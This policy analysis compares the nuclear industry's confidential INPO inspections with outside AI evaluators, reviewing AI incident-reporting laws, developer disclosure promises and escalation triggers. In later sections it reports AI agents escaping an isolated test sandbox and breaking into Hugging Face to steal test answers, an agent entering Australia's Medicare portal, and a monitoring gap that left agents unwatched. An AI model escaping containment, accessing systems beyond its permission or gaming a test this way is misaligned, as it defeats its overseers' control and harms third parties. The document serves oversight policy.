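So the NRC normally learns of a danger from the party responsible for it, and INPO's report serves as a check. INPO's reports also contain much that the law doesn't require anyone to disclose, such as a view that supervisors tolerate sloppy work. Such findings need confidentiality most and rarely justify an emergency call to a regulator.

The same arrangement would be dangerous without such duties on the operators. A custodian could be the only body outside the company that knew of a fault, and the regulator would learn of it only if its inspectors happened to find it or read the right report in time.

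### Whether INPO itself must report

The rules on operators and suppliers do not ordinarily bind INPO, because it neither operates plants nor sells components. The memorandum cannot bind INPO either, because the memorandum is not a contract. But INPO has adopted its own rule, which it describes in the NRC's national report. When INPO finds something that a utility must report, it alerts the utility's managers so that they can evaluate and report it themselves. If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules and has not told the NRC, it "assumes an obligation" to make sure the agency learns of the breach.

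INPO therefore has a self-imposed duty to escalate, though apparently not a legal one. The trigger is fairly clear because federal regulations already define what a utility must report, so INPO need not judge whether a danger is grave enough. INPO always tells the utility first and breaks confidence only after the utility has failed to do what the law already required, which makes it hard for the utility to claim betrayal.

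However, INPO's description of the rule gives no deadline and does not say how long a utility may spend evaluating a problem before INPO treats it as unreported. It is also unclear whether INPO would call the NRC itself or keep pressing the utility to do so. A utility probably could not sue INPO for reporting a breach of the law, but it could help vote out INPO's managers, because the board that elects INPO's president consists largely of utility executives.

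An AI evaluator could write the same rule into its contracts now. It would promise to tell the developer about anything the developer must report by law, and to tell the authority if the developer did not report it. The evaluator would have to add a deadline for the developer's report, and the rule would protect the public only where the law requires the developer to report.

### Seabrook and Nine Mile Point

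In 1990 citizens' groups obtained INPO's reports on the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire, which had just received its full-power licence. Retire Nine Mile One, a coalition that opposed a reactor at Nine Mile Point in New York, complained to Senator D'Amato that the reports described many problems that had not come up in the NRC's licensing process. The coalition said that some of these problems affected crucial safety systems, and that the company admitted it would not deal with them until after the plant was running at full power. It asked how anybody could know that the NRC had complete information about Nine Mile Point when INPO's reports on it were secret, and wanted the NRC to obtain and publish them all.

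The coalition wanted the reactor closed, so it had reason to present the reports as alarming, and its letter does not prove that the NRC was unaware of the faults at Seabrook. But the episode exposed a weakness in the arrangement. A House subcommittee complained that the NRC had not reviewed certain INPO reports before licensing the plant. The NRC replied that it did not have to review every INPO document, because operators were required to report any significant violation to it.

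The NRC nevertheless changed its rules in August 1990, according to GAO, to require resident inspectors to read all INPO reports. Until then, inspectors had largely used their own judgement about which ones to review. Permission to read the reports had not been enough, because busy officials who expected to learn nothing new had little reason to use it. Any AI agreement that gives a government access to an evaluator's reports would similarly need to require a named official to read them by a certain date.

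### The 1991 review

Two members of the House, Peter Kostmayer and Edward Markey, had asked GAO to find out whether the NRC was letting INPO do the NRC's job. Between June 1990 and February 1991, GAO interviewed officials at both bodies and reviewed INPO documents in the NRC's files, congressional hearings, court cases and successive memorandums. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was then relying on INPO's evaluations instead of its own inspections.

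NRC staff told GAO that INPO's findings were very general and that resident inspectors already knew of any significant safety problem in the reports. They said the agency would use the reports in "rare instances", but could not name one. One would expect these answers if operators were meeting their duties and NRC inspectors were doing their jobs, but also if inspectors skimmed the reports without looking for anything new. A plant-by-plant comparison of INPO's findings with what the NRC knew at the time would have been a better test, but GAO does not describe one. Most of its evidence on this point came from officials of two bodies that had just faced criticism from Congress.

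GAO did find an earlier case in which the NRC let INPO's evaluations replace some of its own inspections. From 1979 the NRC sent teams of experienced inspectors to examine how plants were managed, and in 1981 they visited ten plants. INPO was starting similar evaluations, which NRC staff thought effective and more comprehensive than their own. The NRC then cut its special inspections to between three and six a year. These were a small part of its inspection work, but they had served partly as a check on INPO. A regulator with a tight budget will be tempted to do the same with AI evaluators. This would save money, but the regulator would be less likely to discover when its own inspectors would have disagreed with the evaluators.

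GAO's main criticism concerned public warnings. The NRC was issuing about 90 information notices a year, which are public and alert plants to possible safety problems. In about 12 cases over two years, it had dropped a notice because INPO had already warned the industry confidentially. One case involved the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, where poor maintenance and a wrongly placed cable led to a shutdown in June 1989. INPO circulated a report in September. In December, NRC staff decided a notice was needed and began drafting it, but stopped when they learned of INPO's report.

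This did little harm to the plants, since INPO had been quicker. But the public did not learn that the NRC considered the problem relevant to other plants, although many of the underlying facts were available in the operators' own reports. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices whether or not INPO had covered the subject. The NRC's 2007 memorandum partly meets this recommendation. It forbids the agency to base its decision solely on the fact that INPO has dealt with an issue, but allows it to take INPO's work into account.

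### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of INPO's private influence. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. The NRC acted on its own information, and INPO does not appear to have asked it to intervene. INPO took its strongest step in January 1988, when its president, Zack Pate, sent the utility a scathing assessment that blamed corporate leadership as well as plant staff. The utility replaced its top executives within months.

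The assessment probably did more than an NRC order could have, because it came from the industry's own body and showed the company that its peers had lost confidence in it. But the regulator had already closed the plant by then. Before the shutdown, the utility could carry on despite INPO's private criticism. An escalation rule based only on specific legal violations might not have helped either, since management can be weak for years before a reportable event occurs, such as an operator falling asleep at the controls.

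Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had two serious failures, and in both the difficulty was recognising the danger or acting on it. In 1979 the NRC identified a weakness in the system that supplies cooling water to the steam generators. According to GAO, it recommended adding a pump but gave the utility time to study alternatives. An NRC team inspected the plant's management in the summer of 1984. The utility had still not installed the pump when a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the system. The NRC concluded that its inspections had focused too much on management and too little on machinery, and it redesigned them.

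The second failure was discovered in March 2002. Boric acid had leaked through cracks in the reactor's lid and dissolved a cavity through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure. INPO's teams had visited the plant during the years of corrosion, and NRC inspectors were there throughout, but neither body recognised what was happening.

In autumn 2001 the NRC's staff suspected cracks of this kind and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year, but then let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later found that the cost to the owner had strongly influenced that decision. The operator also misled the NRC about its earlier inspections of the lid. In 2006 it paid $28 million under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it accepted that employees had done so knowingly.

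Access to INPO's findings could not have alerted the regulator to the corrosion at Davis-Besse, because INPO had not found it. The operator's duty to report, which normally makes INPO's confidentiality safe, also failed. An AI developer that misunderstood or concealed a problem could defeat both protections in the same way, unless the evaluator or the government examined the systems directly instead of relying on the company's account.

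### New reactor companies stay outside

*A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reported in April that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join INPO, which puts its coverage of the industry in doubt. Of nine companies in the Department of Energy's pilot programme for advanced reactors, only Natura Resources belongs to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. That count may exaggerate the problem, since a company with no operating plant could still join later. But the utilities that founded INPO had just seen the accident at Three Mile Island, while many of the newcomers come from Silicon Valley and have a different safety culture.

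NRC chair Ho Nieh told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh meant this as praise, though a startup might take it as a reason to stay away. According to Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups*, former NRC official Scott Morris said that companies question any structure that does not contribute directly to profit. He also said the NRC had in effect delegated some of its authority over operations and maintenance training to INPO. If a company stays out of INPO, the NRC will have to check that training itself or find someone else to do it.

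The regulator is planning to inspect less. An NRC presentation proposed cutting the agency's routine inspection procedures from 47 to 30, which needed the commissioners' approval, and the agency moved to minimum sampling levels in July 2025. Maria Korsnick, who heads the industry's trade association, said in May 2026 that the changes would reduce routine inspections by 40%, according to POWER's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026). The best argument for the cuts is that the plants have performed very well in recent years. But if inspectors visit less often, the NRC will depend more on operators' honesty and on INPO's findings, which don't cover companies that refuse to let INPO in.

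The NRC's freedom to act on what it reads is also in question. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2026) summarises a February 2026 discussion whose participants thought several developments over the previous year had challenged the agency's independence. They suggested that INPO and the trade association could publicly support a strong regulator. INPO has a practical reason to do so, because keeping its members' reports confidential is easier to defend when the public believes that an independent agency also inspects the plants.

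AI developers also join confidential bodies voluntarily, so a new developer could decline to join the Frontier Model Forum or to admit outside evaluators. Nuclear utilities had strong reasons to accept INPO, including that an insurer reads its reports and that they all feared another accident. A government that wanted similar coverage in AI could require every frontier developer to admit an evaluator but let developers choose among qualified ones.

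## What AI law and company promises require now

INPO can keep its findings confidential because nuclear operators must report most serious problems to the regulator themselves. AI developers also have reporting duties in California and the European Union, and will have them in New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027. But the American duties are far narrower than the nuclear ones, and most begin only after someone has died or been injured. An AI evaluator is therefore more likely than INPO to know of a danger that no law requires anyone to report. California's law gives such an evaluator a way to report some incidents to the state but doesn't require it to.

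### The duties on developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In July, Illinois enacted SB 315, the third state law of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

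The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detailed rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, developers that sign the Code must make a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Developers that don't sign the Code must still obey the Act.

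The table compares the four regimes. New York's terms come from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The Illinois deadlines come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), and the Illinois penalties come from a vendor's summary, Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Law | In force | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
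|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, imminent danger | Since 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | $1 million per violation |
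| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent risks, an appropriate authority | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if the risk is imminent | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
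| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, by severity | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it, while New York's runs from when the developer decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. A developer in New York will therefore find it harder to delay its report by never reaching a formal conclusion.

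The fines in both states apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report an incident, but these laws set no fine for ignoring it. A million dollars is a small sum for the large developers, and they may worry more about the publicity if the Attorney General sues.

Both states may also accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict. New York would still receive copies of the reports. California's law does not require that anything reported under the federal rule also go to California, so the state could know less than it does now.

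The EU has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants. Pustozerova and colleagues report that this duty, in Article 73 of the Act, applies from August 2026, although the EU has deferred the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. China's rules are mostly about content. The Future of Life Institute describes regulations that require generative AI providers to remove unlawful material and to report both that material and misuse by users to the authorities, but says these rules do not directly address catastrophic risks.

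### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI. There are four kinds:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
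- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

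These definitions leave out the earlier case of the evaluator who finds that an agent has copied a model's weights. Nobody has been hurt yet, so the copying is not a critical safety incident on its own. The developer would have to report it only if the agent had deceived the developer to get past its controls in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that copied the weights openly, using a permission somebody forgot to remove, would probably not meet that test.

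The 24-hour rule is also narrower than it appears, because it applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent threat of death or injury, so one of the four events must already have happened. CalMatters (2025) described it more broadly, as applying when companies believe that a risk poses such a threat. For example, a developer might find before release that its model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. It would have no incident to report within 24 hours, even if it knew that a terrorist group was trying to steal the model.

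The state may still learn of such a finding, but more slowly. California and New York require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Developers in California may choose another reasonable schedule, but New York must agree to any change. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. These duties apply only if the developer has made an assessment, so Arnold and Llerena want minimum standards to prevent companies from avoiding reporting by skipping the assessment.

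### What an outside evaluator may do

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from developers and from any "member of the public". An outside evaluator could use this channel, so the law comes close to permitting evaluators to escalate. The permission is weak, however, because the office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. This provision also does not release an evaluator from a confidentiality agreement, and a developer could sue an evaluator that broke one.

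Employees have much better protection. A developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from telling the state Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The California Legislature defined a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A court would probably apply the protection only to the developer's own staff, because the surrounding provisions concern the developer's workplaces and managers. However, the definition describes an evaluator's work rather well and doesn't specify whose employee the person must be.

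If so, two people who see the same logs of copied weights could have very different rights. The developer's security engineer could warn the Attorney General, and the developer could not lawfully punish her. An outside evaluator doing an embedded assessment might breach a contract by sending the same warning. The legislature may not have considered embedded evaluators, who were rare when it passed the law. It could fix this by extending the protection to outsiders who assess catastrophic risks under contract.

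The European Code asks its signatories to give users and third parties clear channels for reporting incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute. These channels also help an evaluator that wants to report, but they don't oblige it to. The company that provides the model has the duty to report to the AI Office.

### Auditors as a new kind of custodian

From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. It also sets rules for the auditors' access and for reporting, keeping and publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The bill had bipartisan support and passed the Illinois House 110–0.

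An annual audit could reveal that a developer failed to report an incident, because the law requires such reports. But it is a poor way to raise an alarm. An auditor that discovers an unreported incident in March needs to know whether it can tell the state that month or must wait until it has finished the audit. SB 315 makes the developer responsible for reporting within 72 hours. Unless the law's audit rules already specify when the auditor can tell the state, its contract with the developer should. INPO's promise to step in when a utility fails to report would be a good model.

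The White House accord of September 2026 creates a different kind of auditor. The accord has no legal force, so it cannot by itself give auditors an enforceable duty to warn the government. No federal agency supervises compliance, so an auditor also has no obvious official to call. A company could address both problems by writing a duty to notify into the auditor's contract and naming the recipient. Companies that signed the accord to avoid stricter regulation may be reluctant to do this, but a board that wanted credible audits would have reason to.

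California legislators proposed two further kinds of outside body in 2025. SB 813 would have had private organisations certify AI developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. The certifiers and auditors would learn things developers wanted to keep confidential, so each would need a rule on what to do about a danger the developer had not reported.

### What developers have promised

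Some developers have also promised to tell governments about dangerous models before any incident occurs. The Future of Life Institute compared their published commitments in late 2025.

Google DeepMind's promise is more cautious. If the company judges that a model has reached one of its "critical capability levels", meaning abilities that could enable severe harm, and that the model poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it says "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where doing so will make frontier AI safer. The company decides whether the risk is material, which information is relevant, which authority is appropriate and whether sharing would help. Even if it decides in favour of disclosure, it has promised only to aim to share, and it has set no deadline. An outsider would find it almost impossible to show that Google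 DeepMind had broken this promise.

Anthropic made a firmer commitment, saying that it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model required stronger protections than the company's second safety level (ASL-2). The trigger was a formal decision that the company had to make anyway, so it was easier to check than a judgement about public safety. But the government would learn little more from the notice than that a model needed those stronger protections. Anthropic rewrote the policy comprehensively in February 2026, so this wording may no longer apply.

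The Institute found no comparable commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the Institute that it had "escalation thresholds and mechanisms" for responding to incidents, but described these as part of its internal procedures. The Chinese developer Z.ai said in a survey response that it had set up 24-hour communication arrangements and contacts with government agencies for particular risks, such as biological and cyber risks. Although self-reported, this is more concrete than an aim to share, because the company says the contacts are already in place.

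State law may have made such promises more binding. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each failure to comply. A company that promises in its framework to notify a federal agency within 48 hours of finding a dangerous capability now risks a penalty if it breaks that promise. This should make the promises more reliable, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "aim to". A state that wants firm commitments would do better to require a notification clause than to penalise only companies that volunteer one and then break it.

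### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the attack had come from agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with its usual safety filters switched off, in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get out, then broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

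SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. Arnold and Llerena found that it arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Three of the law's four types of critical safety incident require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. Only the fourth, deception of the developer, could have applied, and it has three elements.

The first element requires the model to have used deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may have just been using every available means of solving the task, and the public accounts in July did not reveal whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's outside investigation came later, so the analysis could not draw on it.

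The law also excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI's evaluation was meant to elicit hacking only inside the sandbox. As far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, nobody had designed it to produce an attack on a real company, so they thought the exclusion arguably did not apply.

Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest element to satisfy. The breach hurt nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute. Their reading is reasonable, but a prosecutor could argue against it. The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents did both. An incident can also show that a larger disaster has become more likely without being one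 itself. Californian officials nevertheless judged that the breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

Whoever is right, the developer has to settle this question before deciding whether to report. It may need a long investigation to find out whether its agents were deceptive, and in the meantime it can honestly say that it has not discovered a critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a developer to already have the information that reports are supposed to produce.

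The state would not necessarily have learned much from a report either. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI would not have had to disclose how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long it took to notice, or whether similar things had happened before. Its voluntary statement covered much of what the form would have required.

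The Frontier Model Forum argues for a narrow reporting duty, with near misses and early warning signs shared voluntarily, because broad rules would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. That concern about volume is not convincing at present, since NASA screens thousands of aviation reports a month and there are only a handful of frontier developers. The Forum is more convincing when it says that vague definitions lead companies to report inconsistently, as the dispute over the word "deceptive" suggests. But under its solution, governments would hear mainly about disasters, because early warnings would stay with custodians such as the Forum.

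The breach also shows a weakness in copying INPO's escalation rule. Suppose an evaluator had been working inside OpenAI that week, under a contract that required it to tell the state about any incident that OpenAI was legally required to report but had not. If the Californian officials were right, the contract would not have required the evaluator to tell anyone, even though agents had escaped their developer's control and attacked another company.

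### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

SB 53 would have given OpenAI 15 days to report the incident, and the RAISE Act, had it been in force, 72 hours. A delay of about a month would have missed both deadlines. But the incident probably did not qualify under either law. Access to a statistics portal is unlikely to have injured anyone or caused a billion dollars of damage. The deception category would apply only if the agent had deceived its developer, OpenAI, so deceiving the Australian agency would not count.

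If the incident had qualified, OpenAI's report would have gone to the wrong government. California ordinarily requires companies to report to its Office of Emergency Services. That office may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the law doesn't list foreign governments. New York's office may, at its discretion, send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones. In both states, the 24-hour rule directs reports to whatever authority is appropriate to the incident, but it applies only when there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

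Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. Australia could in principle learn of an incident this way, but only after the developer had reported it to the AI Office and officials there had decided to pass it on.

An evaluator that discovered the Medicare breach before OpenAI told anyone would therefore have found little guidance in American law. The affected government needed the information most, because its staff could check the portal, fix the flaw and find out what the agent had seen. Reporting to California's government would not have achieved any of this quickly. To cover such cases, an evaluator's contract should require the evaluator to notify the government whose systems an agent has entered, and should name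 a security contact there so that the warning does not end up in a public inbox.

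## Defining a trigger for imminent AI catastrophe

Lists of reportable events and legal breaches miss some of the worst dangers, so an evaluator's contract also needs a trigger that depends on judgement. A workable version would require the evaluator to warn the government when good evidence points to a real chance of mass harm, the last good opportunity to act may soon pass, and the developer is not doing enough to prevent the harm.

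### Five tests

That definition combines five tests. The table gives a possible setting for each, with illustrative numbers.

| Test | What the evaluator must judge | Possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the outcome could be | More than 50 deaths, $1 billion of damage, or the overthrow of constitutional government |
| Probability | How likely it is if nobody outside the developer acts | At least 5% |
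| Imminence | How soon the last good chance to prevent it will pass | Before the developer's next regular report to the government |
| Quality of evidence | Whether the estimate would survive a second look | Two people have checked the records separately |
| Developer's response | Whether the developer is already doing enough | It is not, or the response needs powers that only a government has |

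The figures for deaths and damage come from California's definition of catastrophic risk. The trigger needs a number because people who agree that a danger is "high" may mean very different things. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) warns that one reader might take the word to mean ten expected deaths and another 1,000 or more.

Probability and quality of evidence are easy to confuse. An evaluator might put the chance of disaster at 5% after three teams have tested a model in different ways, or after one engineer has read an ambiguous line in a log. Another day's work could easily move the second estimate to near zero or to 50%, so it calls for a quick check before anyone contacts a government.

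Good evidence can be hard to get even inside a company. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Evaluators in that position might strongly suspect a problem within a day but need weeks to confirm it. A contract should therefore allow weaker evidence when waiting would use up the time left to act.

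The developer's response matters because developers can fix many problems without government help. When METR tested Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, it found a bug that left some agents' activity unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, so a call to a federal agency would have added little. But Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who visit only occasionally may not learn until the next review whether a developer has fixed a problem. A contract could require the developer to prove by a fixed date that it has fixed the problem, and could treat silence as a failure to act.

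### Imminent harm and an imminent last chance

People usually call a danger imminent when the harm is close, and California's 24-hour reporting rule uses the word in this sense. This definition works for a bomb threat, because police can still clear the building in the final hour, but it works poorly for AI models.

Suppose an evaluator finds on Monday that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and the developer plans to publish the weights on Friday. An attack might be a year away, since somebody would have to obtain materials and succeed in a laboratory. But once the weights are public, anyone can copy them, and the copies cannot be recalled. The last chance to keep the model away from attackers is therefore four days away, even though the harm itself is not imminent.

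Theft of a model's weights has the same effect. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders have time to prepare only while attackers do not know that a capability exists or cannot access a model that has it. Attackers gain that access as soon as someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them too early.

The latest safe time to start a response is the earliest plausible date of harm minus the time the response takes. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues' proposal, a biological design tool produces dangerous proteins unlike any known pathogen, so companies that sell synthetic DNA would not recognise orders for them. Other groups could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. If the DNA companies needed five months to develop better screening, the government would have to learn of the problem within one month to be sure of being ready.

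A single danger can therefore have several deadlines, one for each possible response. After a model's weights are stolen, it is too late to keep them secret, but there may still be time to repair the software flaws that the model could exploit. An evaluator that has missed the deadline for the best response should still warn the government if a less effective one remains possible.

But a last-chance test, read loosely, would cover nearly everything, because every release closes off some option. A drafter could limit it to irreversible steps, mainly the theft or publication of weights and an agent's escape to computers the developer cannot reach. Releasing a model on the developer's own servers would not normally count, since the developer can restrict or withdraw it later. The evaluator should also consider when the government would otherwise find out. An emergency call is unnecessary if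 the developer's next quarterly summary to California will describe the danger in time for officials to act.

### OpenAI's threshold before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account because she had described scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources.

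OpenAI banned the school shooting suspect's account but did not contact Canadian police until after the shooting. Its threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it said it had found no credible or imminent planning, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*.

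OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that the company had since made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers now allow that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence even without mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria.

O'Leary said the work on the criteria began "several months ago", which suggests it started before the shooting. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when reporters asked for the exact date. If the new criteria were in use before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned and warned the police in time. The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports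 that the minister later asked the company to recheck messages it had flagged earlier, and said its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him this was already under way. An evaluator that loosens its trigger should likewise recheck the findings it had decided not to escalate.

The ban was a kind of last chance, because once OpenAI had closed the account, it could no longer watch there for signs that the planning was becoming more specific. The shooter had a second account, but OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public. Under a last-chance test, the reviewers would have had to decide whether to make a referral before they closed the first account.

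None of this proves that OpenAI should call the police much more often. Officers had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, so another warning might have changed nothing. People also know about this account only because a massacre followed, and banned users who never hurt anyone attract no attention. OpenAI says it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress of needless police involvement (Israel National News, *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*).

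The wording of the threshold may not have decided the matter. Lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia is also suing over the failure to warn (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). If the team did overrule those recommendations, a better definition of imminence would have helped less than giving the decision to someone whose job was not to protect the company's image. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic for internet policy, argues that commitments such as OpenAI's need enforceable legal duties behind them.

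The Tumbler Ridge case differs from one an evaluator would face. The danger came from a user, not from a model acting on its own, although *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports a journalist's finding that ChatGPT taught the shooter to get around its safeguards. OpenAI was deciding whether to report a customer, whereas an evaluator would be reporting the company that gave it access. OpenAI also has hundreds of millions of users, so even a very accurate test would flag many harmless people. An evaluator handles far fewer findings and can use a looser trigger.

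Demanding details is also a problem in AI. An evaluator that discovers a model can help build a weapon will almost never know who will use the weapon, against whom or when. If its contract treats a danger as imminent only when the evaluator can name the target, the means and the date, the evaluator will almost never be able to use the clause.

### What existing proposals leave open

O'Brien and colleagues wanted governments to hear about dangerous capabilities before anyone used them. They interviewed 66 experts and proposed a system with three roles. "Finders", who include developers and contracted evaluators such as METR, would report a capability to a coordinator, preferably a government office. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to "defenders", such as the agency responsible for cybersecurity or public health. They took their definition of a dual-use capability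 from a 2023 executive order, which covered capabilities that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Its examples were help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful hacking and evasion of human control.

They left standards bodies and industry to agree on thresholds for when a finder must report. Many of the experts they interviewed independently complained that existing definitions were too vague. As a model, they suggested the scheme that the cybersecurity agency CISA uses for software flaws, which sorts each flaw by the action it requires, from tracking it to acting at once. The one threshold they offered was for use inside the government, where a severe and pressing threat of hundreds or thousands of deaths should go to the President and the National Security Council. They also noted that there was no clear way to settle a dispute between an evaluator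 and a developer about how serious a finding was, a problem that an escalation clause will probably face.

Some of the experts also warned that capabilities may become dangerous through many small improvements, none of which looks like an emergency. An evaluator that compares each model only with the previous one could miss this, so it should also compare each model with a fixed standard, such as whether a novice can complete a particular task with the model's help.

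*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a trigger meant to avoid the need to predict a catastrophe. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a non-expert carry out a particular kind of cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If it then found a non-expert using the model for that kind of attack on an electricity substation, it would have to report this even if the attack did not cut off any power.

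Nuclear plants already report precursors to accidents. In 2024 an operator notified the NRC that a secondary containment structure had been out of service for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor core would melt. Ortega contrasts this report with the OECD's definition of a serious hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" grave harm. Staff who learned at night of a planned attack on a water treatment plant might struggle to judge whether it met that definition with no water engineer on call.

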